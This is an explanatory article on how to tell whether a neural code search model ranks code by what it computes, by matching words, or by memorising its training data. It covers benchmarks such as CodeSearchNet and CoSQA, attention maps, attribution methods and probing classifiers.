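# How to tell whether a code search model has learned what code does or only memorised its dataset

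## What a code search model does and what it might have learned

Code search is finding code that does what a person asks for in ordinary language. A programmer types "convert seconds to time", and a search system returns functions from a collection, best match first. The collection may be one company's repository or millions of functions from GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects. Coding agents (programs that use a language model to edit software) also have to search a repository before they can make useful changes to it.

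A code search model, or code retriever, does the ranking. Most current ones are neural networks trained on large sets of matched text and code, and many score well on published tests. A good score does not by itself show that the network represents what code does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked in *COSEA* whether a search model has learned to represent the meaning of code and queries "rather than just memorizing the association on the dataset".

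One query and three small Python functions are enough to show the difficulty. The query is "convert seconds to time".

```python
# Snippet A
def seconds_to_time(seconds):
    hours, rest = divmod(seconds, 3600)
    minutes, secs = divmod(rest, 60)
    return f"{hours:02d}:{minutes:02d}:{secs:02d}"

# Snippet B
def time_to_seconds(time):
    hours, minutes, seconds = time.split(":")
    return int(hours) * 3600 + int(minutes) * 60 + int(seconds)

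# Snippet C
def fmt(n):
    a, b = divmod(n, 3600)
    c, d = divmod(b, 60)
    return f"{a:02d}:{c:02d}:{d:02d}"
```

Snippet A does what the query asks. For the input 3725, it returns "01:02:05". Snippet C is a copy of A with meaningless names, so it does the same. Snippet B does the reverse, taking "01:02:05" and returning 3725, but its name contains every word of the query except "convert". C contains none of them.

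### From a query to a ranking

The usual code search model is an embedding model. It turns the query into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding) and turns each snippet into another list of the same length. Cambronero, Li and colleagues (2019), in *When Deep Learning Met Code Search*, describe the design as two functions, one for queries and one for code, that map into a single shared space. The two may be separate networks or one network with the same weights for both jobs. The system then compares the query's vector **q** with each snippet's vector **c**, most often by the cosine of the angle between them:

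$$\cos(\mathbf q,\mathbf c)=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf c}{\lVert\mathbf q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf c\rVert}=\frac{\sum_k q_k c_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model maps the query to (3, 4), snippet A to (4, 3), B to (0, 5) and C to (5, 0). Each vector has length 5, and the dot products with the query are 24, 20 and 15. Dividing by 25, the product of the two lengths, gives cosines of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. The model therefore returns A, then B, then C, which ranks the inverse function above a correct one.

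This design makes search fast because a system can compute the vectors of all its snippets in advance. When a query arrives, the system only has to compute one more vector and look for its neighbours. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) chose the design for that reason in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, but noted that models which let query and code interact more closely can perform better. Each snippet's vector is fixed before anybody types a query, so if the vector for A does not record which way the conversion runs, no wording of the query can recover that information.

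### Training on matched pairs

An encoder gets its vectors from training, and the standard method is contrastive: pull matching pairs together and push everything else apart. Suresh, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *CoRNStack*, give a typical recipe. They take functions from public repositories, use each function's docstring (the short description a programmer writes inside it) as a stand-in for a query, and treat the function itself as the right answer. For the *i*-th pair in a training batch, the loss is

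$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\mathbf q_i,\mathbf c_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(\mathbf q_i,\mathbf c_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the matching function and all the wrong answers, or negatives, in the batch. Some negatives are the answers to other queries. Others are "hard" negatives, functions that an existing model already places close to the query. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right function out of the batch, and training lowers the loss by raising that probability. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in cosine count. With A as the match, B and C as negatives and the cosines above, the fraction is 0.39 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.07, the value Suresh and colleagues use, the fraction is 0.90 and the loss is about 0.10.

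That calculation treats C as a wrong answer, although C computes the same thing as A. The loss ignores behaviour and counts a function as right only if it came with that docstring. Suresh and colleagues try to remove false negatives by dropping any candidate whose score exceeds 95% of the true match's score under an existing model. If that model gave the cosines above, the cut-off would be 0.91, so C, at 0.60, would stay in. Training would then push a correct function with uninformative names further from the query.

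Shared words are an unusually good clue in docstring pairs. Husain and colleagues point out that the same person often writes the documentation and the code at the same time, so the two share a vocabulary that someone searching later would not use. Most negatives are also about unrelated tasks. In a batch of functions that resize images, read tax tables and open network sockets, the word "seconds" is enough to identify snippet A, and whether A divides by 3600 or by 360 makes no difference to the loss. Hard negatives reduce this problem, but a mined negative is another function from the corpus, seldom a copy of the right one with a single constant changed.

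Some docstrings also describe their code wrongly. Suresh and colleagues had a language model judge whether the code fully answered its paired text, on samples of 10,000 pairs. It accepted 55.8% of pairs from the CodeSearchNet dataset, 52.9% from The Stack v2, a much larger collection of public code, and 77.1% from their own filtered set. Automatic judgements are imprecise, and "fully answers" is a strict standard. But when a description does not fit the code, a model can lower its loss on that pair by matching words or memorising the pair, not by representing what the code does.

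### Scoring a ranking

Two simple measures recur in this field. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Hit@k is the share of queries with at least one correct result among the first k. Suppose a test has three queries, each with one labelled answer, and the collection contains only our three snippets. The model returns them in the order A, B, C for every query.

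| Query | Labelled answer | Its rank | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| convert seconds to time | A | 1 | 1 |
| convert time to seconds | B | 2 | 0.50 |
| show a duration as hours, minutes and seconds | C | 3 | 0.33 |

MRR is (1 + 0.50 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.61. Hit@1 is 1/3, Hit@2 is 2/3 and Hit@3 is 1. With one correct answer per query, Hit@k equals Recall@k, the share of all correct answers that appear in the first k results.

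In the third row, the model put A first, and A would serve that user just as well as C. The model still gets a third of a point because the measure gives credit only for the labelled result, which is C.

Many newer benchmarks report nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). This metric gives correct results less credit the lower they rank, then divides the total credit by the highest total possible. If there is only one correct answer and it appears at rank r within the first ten, the score is 1/log₂(1 + r), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third.

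### CodeSearchNet and the benchmarks after it

Much of this work uses CodeSearchNet, a dataset that Husain and colleagues at GitHub and Microsoft released in 2019. They collected about 6.5 million functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, of which about 2.3 million had documentation. They cut each description to its first paragraph, removed very short functions, tests and near-duplicates, and split the function-description pairs 80-10-10 for training, validation and testing. In their main test, a model gets one docstring and must find the matching function among 999 distractors. Random guessing would give an MRR below 0.01. Their best model, which used self-attention (the mechanism in today's language models), reached 0.70. A neural "bag of words", which averages word vectors and ignores word order, reached 0.62.

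A bag-of-words encoder assigns "convert seconds to time" and "convert time to seconds" the same vector because they contain the same words, so it ranks A and B in the same order for both queries. Such a model could reach 0.62, which suggests that little of the test depended on telling queries like these apart.

The team also built a smaller and more realistic test from 99 web-search queries, with some 4,000 relevance ratings by programmers. On the functions that the programmers had rated, the order reversed, with the bag of words averaging an nDCG of 0.57 and the self-attention model 0.49. The team attributed this to keyword matching, and concluded that search methods seemed to operate mainly on identifiers, the names of functions and variables. The raters repeatedly saw snippet B's error in the search results. For example, "convert int to string" would bring up `stringToInt`. Cambronero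 and colleagues found much the same in a separate comparison that year, where a simple bag-of-words network beat two more elaborate ones that used word order.

Those models are old, and today's are far stronger. There is also a broader test, *CoIR* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which combines ten datasets covering eight tasks and 14 programming languages. Li, Dong and colleagues built it partly because many models had by then overfitted CodeSearchNet. But CodeSearchNet and datasets derived from it make up over 85% of CoIR's corpus, according to calculations in *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own benchmark, CoREB, uses rewritten programming-contest problems and decides which solutions are correct by running them.

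*CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests search across whole repositories rather than single functions. It has more than 180,000 queries at three levels, from traditional code search to finding the code to edit in response to a bug report or feature request. The strong model Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 71.7 (nDCG@10, out of 100) on traditional search and 20.3 on finding the code to edit. The first score should therefore not be taken as a measure of general competence. But the drop does not reveal how much of that score came from understanding code and how much from memorisation, because nearly everything changes between the two levels: the queries are longer, each has about twice as many relevant passages, and the wrong answers come from the same project as the right ones.

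### Three accounts of a high score

Suppose a model has a high score on a test like these. Three different things could be producing it.

**Functional semantics.** The model scores a snippet by what it computes. If two snippets give the same outputs for the same inputs, they get the same score for any query, whatever their names, comments and layout. If an edit stops a snippet from doing what the query describes, its score falls. No model could meet this standard for all programs, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same thing. But a model might nearly meet it for the kind of short functions people search for.

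In **lexical matching**, the model scores a snippet by how well the words in its names and comments match the words in the query. Snippets with the same words get the same score, even if they compute different things. BM25, the classic keyword formula, counts only exact matches and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model is a better lexical matcher because it can also match related words, such as "duration" and "time".

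A model has learned a **memorised association** when it scores a snippet highly for a query because the two, or near copies of them, were paired in its training data. The exact test is to train the same model again without the pair and its copies, and check whether the snippet ranks lower.

Functional semantics and lexical matching describe which features of the code drive the score, while memorisation describes where the link between query and code came from. A memorised link can depend on names, layout or anything else that made the training example recognisable. This distinction affects what each explanation predicts for three changes to the running example: removing the names from A (which turns it into C), changing what A does while keeping its names (for example, replacing the 60 with 100, so that 3725 becomes "01:01:25"), and using a query and snippet with no counterpart in training.

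| | Names removed | Behaviour changed, names kept | Pair is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional semantics | Score holds | Score falls | Score holds |
| Lexical matching | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds if the words fit as well |
| Memorised association | Score falls if the link hangs on the names | Score mostly holds, since the edited copy is still a near copy | Score falls |

No single column is enough to tell the three accounts apart. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieval gets worse when names are removed, which counts against pure functional semantics but is expected under both of the other accounts. A failure to score the altered copy of A lower is ambiguous in the same way. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor, 2026) contains 939 Python tasks built around wrong copies of this sort. A model that does well on truly new pairs may just be good at matching words.

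All three can also operate in one model at once. The cosine makes this easy because its dot product is a sum, and different parts of the vectors can each add to it. Suppose that answering the query adds 0.2 to a snippet's score, matching words add 0.5, and having been paired with the query in training adds 0.3. If A was the snippet paired with the query, A gets 1.0, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.2, so the ranking is again A, B, C. Somebody who looked inside this model and reported that it represents behaviour would be right. But matching words add more to the score than behaviour does, so the inverse function still ranks above the correct one. Evidence that a model represents behaviour therefore doesn't show that behaviour decides its ranking.

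### When a name is good evidence

Relying on names is not always cheating, because programmers use them to record what code is for, which its behaviour often leaves open. Astronomers, for example, measure small angles in arcseconds, with 60 to an arcminute and 3,600 to a degree. The function `fmt` in snippet C could therefore equally well turn 3,725 arcseconds into 1 degree, 2 minutes and 5 seconds of arc. C's computation doesn't show whether n is a time or an angle, but the name `seconds_to_time` does, so a person who wanted a time would be right to prefer A.

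Some tasks need information about the names themselves. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional abstraction, which groups programs that do the same job, from implementation fidelity, which preserves information about how they were written, including naming habits. Identifying a program's author depends on the second kind of information, so an embedding that discarded it would be worse for that task.

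So a model can rank A above C without making an error. Ranking B above C, or the altered copy of A above C, is an error, because in those cases the behaviour determines the right answer and the model has ranked by the names instead. The names are then what machine learning researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer on the dataset but stops doing so when conditions change. Most docstring benchmarks don't include such a change, as functions called `seconds_to_time` nearly always do convert seconds to time.

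### Why a held-out score leaves the question open

The usual defence against memorisation is to score a model on held-out data, examples that its developers kept out of training. Suppose the benchmark labels A as the answer to the first query. A model that ranks by behaviour puts A and C tied at the top, while one that matches words puts A and B there. A model that has memorised the query paired with a near copy of A puts A first and the others anywhere below it. Ties aside, all three earn a reciprocal rank of 1, because the models differ in how they order B and C, and the score depends only on the position of A.

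Holding data out prevents memorisation less than it seems to, because open-source code contains a lot of duplication and near copies can end up on both sides of the split. It also doesn't stop a model from scoring well by relying on words, because the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and follow the same naming habits. Part of a held-out score therefore measures how well the model fits that source. Cambronero and colleagues found that every supervised model did markedly better when trained on pairs from the same source as the test queries, with no overlap between the two, than when trained on docstrings.

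A higher score than BM25 does not by itself show that a model understands code. In *Scientific Code Search at Scale*, Pantha, Kumbam and colleagues (2026) used function docstrings as queries to search 117,950 snippets of scientific code. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B reached an MRR of 0.76 (counting the first ten results), while BM25 reached 0.30. Exact word overlap clearly does not explain all of the model's score. The difference could come from matching related words, representing behaviour, or exposure to the same repositories in training, a risk Pantha and colleagues raise. With bare function names as queries, the same model's MRR fell to 0.18.

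The gap also depends on how well the keyword system is set up. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked files in Python repositories using curated issue descriptions. An embedding model led BM25 by 0.121 in nDCG@10 when BM25 indexed short chunks of each file, but by only 0.034 when it indexed whole files. When a language model also added likely identifiers to the query, BM25 led by 0.081. The language model may have seen the repositories before, so this result does not prove that the embedding model's original lead came entirely from vocabulary. It does show that beating a keyword baseline is weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond vocabulary.

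Sometimes a dataset's labels favour matching words over matching behaviour. CoSQA, a dataset of real web queries matched with Python functions, includes the query "how to make seconds to time in python". Xue and colleagues audited CoSQA for *Beyond Retrieval* and found that the function marked as correct is `time2seconds`, which does the reverse conversion and is essentially the same as snippet B. A model that matches words therefore scores better on this pair than one that ranks by behaviour. They checked 80 test pairs by hand and judged about 37.5% of them plainly mislabelled.

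## Reading attention maps and individual search results

A held-out score cannot separate the three accounts, so another approach is to look at how the model processes individual queries and judge whether that processing makes sense. Wang and colleagues did this with COSEA in 2020 to address a question they had raised about memorisation.

### COSEA and its two heat maps

COSEA copies a habit of experienced programmers, who read code in blocks and not one token (word or symbol) at a time. It does so by convolution. Each layer slides a small window along the snippet and combines the vectors inside the window into one, so the vectors in higher layers cover longer stretches of code. Between layers, the model multiplies each vector by an attention weight, which sets how much of that vector the next layer receives. For the vector **v**ᵢ at position *i*, the weight and the rescaled vector are

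$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf v_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf v_j)},\qquad \mathbf z_i=\alpha_i\,\mathbf v_i$$

Here **a** is a vector the layer learns in training. The weights are positive and add up to 1. After the last layer, a final set of weights of the same kind averages the block vectors into the snippet's embedding. COSEA embeds queries without convolution, as a weighted average of word vectors.

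The data came from StaQC, a collection of question titles and code from Stack Overflow. It has 147,546 Python pairs and 119,519 SQL pairs, which Wang and colleagues split at random into 75% for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing. For each test query, the model ranked 50 snippets, the correct one and 49 drawn at random. COSEA reached an MRR of 0.764 on Python and 0.587 on SQL, where guessing would give 0.09. On the same Python test, the bag-of-words network from Cambronero and colleagues reached 0.728, so a model that ignores blocks and word order can achieve most of COSEA's score.

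To see what COSEA had learned, Wang and colleagues coloured the words in two queries and their top-ranked snippets by attention weight. In the Python example, the heaviest query words were "django" (a framework for building websites), "select", "random", "record" and "database", and the heaviest code fragments were `content.objects.all` and `all().orderby`. In the SQL example, COSEA put weight on "sqlite", "column", "items" and "value" in the query, and on `select * from`, `question where topic` and `topic = string` in the code. Query and code had almost no words in common. Wang and colleagues concluded that COSEA "really has learned how to represent code and query".

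### What the two maps leave open

COSEA computes the code weights from the code vectors and the learned vector **a**, without using the query. It would therefore produce the same map of the Django snippet if the query were "delete every record". A reader may see a match between the highlighted query words and the highlighted code, but the model did not use the query to choose that code.

The highlighted fragments that Wang and colleagues list also end at `orderby`, before the argument that sets the order. In Django, a question mark as that argument gives a random order, and a field name gives a sorted one. The fragments therefore fit code that fetches the newest record just as well as code that fetches a random one.

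This map is consistent with all three accounts. "Django" and "random" are rare, informative words, so any reasonable keyword formula would also give them a high weight. The lack of shared words rules out exact matching, but not matching between related words such as "record" and `objects`. Memorisation is also possible, because fetching a random record is a common problem with a standard answer that could easily recur in the training data.

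Both examples are successes, but COSEA put the wrong snippet first for about a third of the Python queries, so readers can't tell whether the maps look different when it is wrong. There is no map from another model for comparison.

### Do attention weights explain an output?

In 2019, researchers used text classifiers to debate the more general question of whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the output.

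"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. It scored their agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings of the words are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In recurrent networks, which read a text in order and mix each word's vector with those around it, τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In simple networks that process each word separately and then average the results, it was about 0.65 on both.

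Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights in trained recurrent networks and left everything else alone. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found another set that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. A heat map of either set would look like a reason for the prediction, but the two reasons conflict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the second. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, but a real network computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest. Nobody had shown a model that would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. On film reviews, one of these models matched the original's accuracy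 with clearly different weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 (F1, which combines precision and recall) with the original network's learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival network's weights. So the learned weights carried information about which words were useful. On two news datasets, though, making all the weights equal barely reduced the original network's performance, and they thought it pointless to ask what attention explains in those cases.

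Jain and Wallace showed that a different set of weights could give the same output, but this does not show that the actual weights played no part. They also concede that gradients are not the ground truth. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention can pick out useful words, but this does not explain why a model gave a particular output, and their own rival models can produce the same outputs with different maps. They distinguish *plausible* explanations, which make sense to a person, from *faithful* ones, which reflect what the model computed. COSEA's heat maps are plausible, but the conclusion that Wang and colleagues drew from them requires faithful ones.

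On this evidence, COSEA's query maps are more trustworthy than its code maps. COSEA encodes a query as a weighted average of separate word vectors, much like the networks in which attention agreed fairly well with gradients, but its code encoder mixes neighbouring tokens at every layer. COSEA also passes a version of the equal-weights test, since Wang and colleagues found that removing the layer-wise attention lowered its MRR.

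Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention to explain a model's predictions when other methods exist specifically to measure the importance of input words. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose tasks where attention agreed with measures of importance, and found that attention maps still did not improve people's trust in the model or their reliance on it.

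All methods of this kind have a further limit in code search. Suppose a perfectly faithful map shows that `seconds`, `time` and `3600` decided the score of snippet A. Snippet B contains all three but does the reverse conversion, so the map for A doesn't show whether the model can tell the two snippets apart.

### Splitting a score into token pairs

A search score comes from two inputs, so a better map would show which query token goes with which code token. For many embedding models, simple algebra gives one. If the query vector is a weighted average of token vectors **u**ᵢ, and the code vector is a weighted average of token vectors **v**ⱼ, then

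$$\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf c=\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\mathbf u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j\beta_j\mathbf v_j\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,(\mathbf u_i\cdot\mathbf v_j)$$

With mean pooling, which takes a plain average, every α is 1 divided by the number of query tokens and every β is 1 divided by the number of code tokens. COSEA's final embeddings also fit the general formula, but its heat maps show only weights like α and β. They leave out **u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ, the only factor that depends on both the query and the code. A query token and a code token can both have large weights and still add nothing to the score, or lower it, if this dot product is zero or negative.

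Take the example from the previous section, where the query vector was (3, 4), snippet A's was (4, 3) and the cosine was 0.96. Reduce the query to two tokens, "seconds" at (6, 2) and "time" at (0, 6), and the snippet to three, `seconds` at (8, 1), `time` at (1, 7) and `divmod` at (3, 1). Their averages are the same two vectors as before. The pair "seconds" and `seconds` has a dot product of 6 × 8 + 2 × 1 = 50. Dividing by 6 (the number of pairs) and by 25 (the product of the two vectors' lengths) gives its share of the cosine, 0.33. The other pairs work the same way:

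| | `seconds` | `time` | `divmod` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seconds" | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| "time" | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.96 |

The six cells add up to exactly 0.96 before rounding, because a dot product distributes over sums. The two pairs of identical words contribute 0.61, nearly two thirds of the total, so the model appears to mostly match words.

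The table shows how the tokens' contributions add up to the score, but it does not predict how the score would change if a token were removed. `divmod` contributes 0.17, yet removing it changes the snippet's vector to (4.5, 4) and raises the cosine to 0.98, because the average then points in nearly the same direction as the query.

A bigger problem is that the example gives each token a fixed vector, whereas in a transformer, the type of network behind most current embedding models, every layer mixes information between positions. By the last layer, the vector at `seconds` may hold information about `divmod`, the constant 3600 or the order of the steps. The arithmetic behind the cell for "seconds" and `seconds` is then still exact, but the cell no longer measures the effect of the word. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*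 that aligning token vectors is not the same as aligning input tokens, and that inspecting such alignments can mislead.

### Attribution methods for two encoders

Some methods trace the score past the last layer, back towards the input. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed one for models that encode two inputs separately. It starts from a blank text made of padding tokens and moves in small steps to the real one, recording at each step how sensitive the embedding is to each input feature. Averaging over the steps gives a matrix **J** for each text. For inputs **a** and **b** with blank references **r** and **s**, the contribution of a pair of features is

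$$A_{ij}=(a_i-r_i)\,(\mathbf J_a^{\mathsf T}\mathbf J_b)_{ij}\,(b_j-s_j)$$

Adding up the features that belong to each token gives a table like the one above, and its cells sum to the model's score. This is guaranteed only if the model gives the blank text a score of zero and uses a dot product instead of the cosine, so the model needs retraining. These changes lowered the best model's result on a sentence-similarity test by 1.7 points.

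Splitting the score only at the last layer can hide negative contributions. When Möller and colleagues split the score at the output, 95% of the contributions were positive. One layer further down, 38% were negative, and in one example the word "poorly" lowered the score, as it should. A few bright cells were not a reliable summary of the score, because the top 5% of pairs accounted for 77% of it on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points.

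BiLRP, introduced by Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, works backwards from the similarity score. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons below it according to how much each contributed. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) tested BiLRP on a task with known answers. They trained a model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so a correct map should link only matching nouns. BiLRP's maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, against 0.67 for a direct comparison of token vectors. The direct comparison linked matching words of every kind, though the model had learned to disregard most of them. Splitting a code search model's score at the last layer could likewise make the model appear to match every shared word, even if it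 had learned to ignore the irrelevant ones.

On ordinary text, these methods have mostly revealed crude strategies. Vasileiou and Eberle found that models without special training for similarity relied heavily on identical tokens. In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) extended the earlier method to models not retrained for it, and found that these models mostly ignore negation and have a lexical bias. Opitz and colleagues caution that no attribution method is guaranteed to be faithful, and suggest treating each as one piece of evidence.

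### Recent uses on code

Researchers still use attention maps to interpret code models. *When More Retrieval Hurts*, a 2025 paper on generating code reviews, infers from the attention in one example that its model uses retrieved text effectively.

In *XSearch*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used attention to argue the opposite of what Wang and colleagues did. They trained CodeBERT, an early transformer for code, on CodeSearchNet and found that its attention fell on the first tokens of a snippet, such as the function name. They called this a shortcut. Their attention map alone would be no better evidence than COSEA's, but they also tested the model on CoSQA+, a version of CoSQA with several correct snippets per query. CodeBERT's MRR fell from 0.672 on CodeSearchNet's Python test to 0.018 on CoSQA+. A model that relied on function names might well fail like that, but CoSQA+'s queries and labels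 also differ from CodeSearchNet's in other ways, so the drop doesn't confirm that explanation.

In one case study by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model received a query about turning a string into dictionaries and returned code that only split the string and printed it. When they masked the word "dictionaries", the query's embedding barely changed. This experiment covers only one query, but it explains the error better than a heat map could.

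Liu and colleagues' own model, XSearch, uses the map to rank results. It groups the query's words into concepts, finds the best-matching line of code for each, and averages those matches to get the score, so the highlighted lines do affect the result. But they measured the "faithfulness" of the highlights by comparing them with labels that a language model had written, which in Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms measures plausibility. The vector for a line also depends on the rest of the snippet, as in any transformer.

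*NS3* (Arakelyan, Hakhverdyan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that scores how well each code token fits a noun phrase in the query and uses those scores in the final ranking. The part of the model that produces the scores was first trained on labels derived partly from keyword matches, including substrings and a list of synonyms. A map of such scores can therefore show what the model used to rank results, even if the scores only reflect matching words.

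### Running a case study that can fail

Case studies are still useful because they suggest explanations that people wouldn't think of from a score alone. But they count as evidence only if they could have shown the model failing.

The first step is to draw the queries at random, before anyone has seen a map. If two random cases both look right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence). If thirty out of thirty look right, the limit is about 10%. The sample should include queries that the model gets wrong, and counting the causes of those errors is more useful than showing a favourite example. Liu and colleagues sorted 93 of XSearch's failures by cause. In the largest group, 32.3%, the query described something that the labelled code didn't contain.

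It also helps to write down in advance what a bad map would look like, because people are easily persuaded by matching words and can make this mistake when judging a heat map. In a user study by Liu and colleagues, programmers who chose between snippets without any explanation were right 69.5% of the time, and their mistakes, according to interviews, came mainly from shared keywords.

Each attention map needs two others for comparison. The first comes from the same network before training, when its weights are random. If this map looks as sensible as the trained model's, that appearance comes from the network's design or the reader's interpretation. The second comes from a word-matching baseline, such as each word's contribution to a BM25 score. If a reader can't pick out the trained model's map without labels, the map gives no reason to think that the model has learned more than vocabulary.

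The next step is to delete the highlighted tokens and rank the snippets again. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026), a paper on searching across text and images, similarly replaces the tokens with the highest attribution scores with padding, on the grounds that these scores alone don't establish what determines retrieval. Deleting any tokens damages a snippet, so the change in rank should be compared with the change after deleting the same number of tokens at random. Rank matters here rather than score, because a snippet's score can fall without another snippet overtaking it.

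Suppose a map of snippet A highlights its name, `seconds_to_time`. If A keeps its rank when the name is deleted, the map was wrong about what mattered. If A drops much further than it does after random deletions, the name did matter, but the cause could be either lexical matching or a memorised link. If the map instead highlighted `divmod` and `3600`, a large drop after deleting them would fit functional semantics better, although a model that only associates 3600 with time would also rank A lower.

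For every case that looks like understanding, someone should read the nearest training examples. The model's embeddings can find the training queries closest to the test query and the training snippets closest to the retrieved code, and a plain text search can catch copies that the embeddings miss. If the training set pairs "get a random row in Django" with nearly the same line of code, COSEA's first example can't count as generalisation, however sensible its heat map looks.

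## Training a probe and checking that it measures the model

An attribution map explains one score token by token, but some properties, such as the direction of a conversion, belong to a whole function rather than to any single token. To test whether a model's vectors contain information about such a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the vectors alone. If the probe is right about functions outside its training set, the vectors must contain something related to the property. That may only be something simpler, such as the length of the code, so most of the work in a careful probing study goes into ruling out simpler explanations.

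### The procedure

Suppose the property is whether a function converts a number of seconds to a clock time, as in snippet A, or the reverse, as in snippet B. The labels should come from running the code. A function that returns "01:02:05" for 3725 gets one label, and a function that returns 3725 for "01:02:05" gets the other. If the labels came from function names instead, a probe that only detected names would score perfectly.

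In *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes (2023) tested eight models of code on 15 properties of Java code, such as the number of distinct operators in a method. They used 10,000 samples per property, divided equally among the classes, so with ten classes, always guessing the same one is right only 10% of the time. For numerical properties, the probe chose a class instead of estimating a number. If it had estimated numbers, it could have scored deceptively well by predicting high complexity for every long method.

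The next step is to freeze the model's weights while the probe trains. Otherwise, the training would also train the model to represent the property that the probe is meant to detect.

The next step is to choose which vectors to probe. For a code search model, the natural choice is the final embedding, pooled exactly as in the search system, because the search computes cosine similarity from these embeddings alone. Earlier layers and single tokens can show whether the information existed somewhere before pooling. Karmakar and Robbes used the vector of one summary token at every layer. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares one token position, several positions joined together, and the whole sequence. More positions give the probe more information, but an ordinary embedding search doesn't use their separate vectors.

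Anyone who probes many layers must choose among them without using the test data. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a language model's hidden state before it wrote any code to predict whether that code would pass its tests. For each of 50 random splits of the data, Di Cicco chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data alone. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, so which layer came out best was partly a matter of chance.

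The usual probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the vector's entries into a probability:

$$P(y=1\mid\mathbf c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf c+b)}}$$

Training changes only the probe's weights **w** and constant *b*. A nonlinear probe, such as a network with one hidden layer, may detect a property that the model stores in a form no weighted sum can pick up. However, a linear probe is less able to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) similarly advises using a probe with far fewer parameters than the model.

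Another reason to start with a linear probe is that code search ranks snippets by cosine, which for a fixed query is a weighted sum of the entries of the snippet's vector, scaled to length 1. If no weighted sum of those entries separates functions like A from functions like B, no query vector can rank every function like A above every function like B. Sun and colleagues used a probe with one hidden layer on all 14 of their embedding models and averaged five runs with different random seeds. Using the same probe makes the models comparable, but a high score from it does not show that ranking by cosine could depend on the property.

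The last step is to test the probe on held-out examples. This matters even for a linear probe, which can fit any labels on up to *d* + 1 examples if their *d*-dimensional vectors are affinely independent. Di Cicco had 444 tasks and 2,560-dimensional vectors, so a linear probe could have reached perfect accuracy on the training tasks even with random labels.

### How a probe misleads

A high score on held-out data can still be misleading, because the probe may have memorised answers that recur there. In Python, the token `=` has the same type wherever it occurs, so a probe for token types only has to recognise the token and recall its type. Whole snippets also have recurring parts, such as common function names and boilerplate, which a probe could memorise in the same way.

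A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the property. In Di Cicco's data, the length of the task description alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The probe on the model's states reached 0.881. To see how much of the probe's score came from length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between length and each of the states' 2,560 dimensions, subtracted it, and trained the probe again. The AUC fell only to 0.842. But this removes only the straight-line effect of length, so a probe that relied on other signs of a difficult task would have kept its score.

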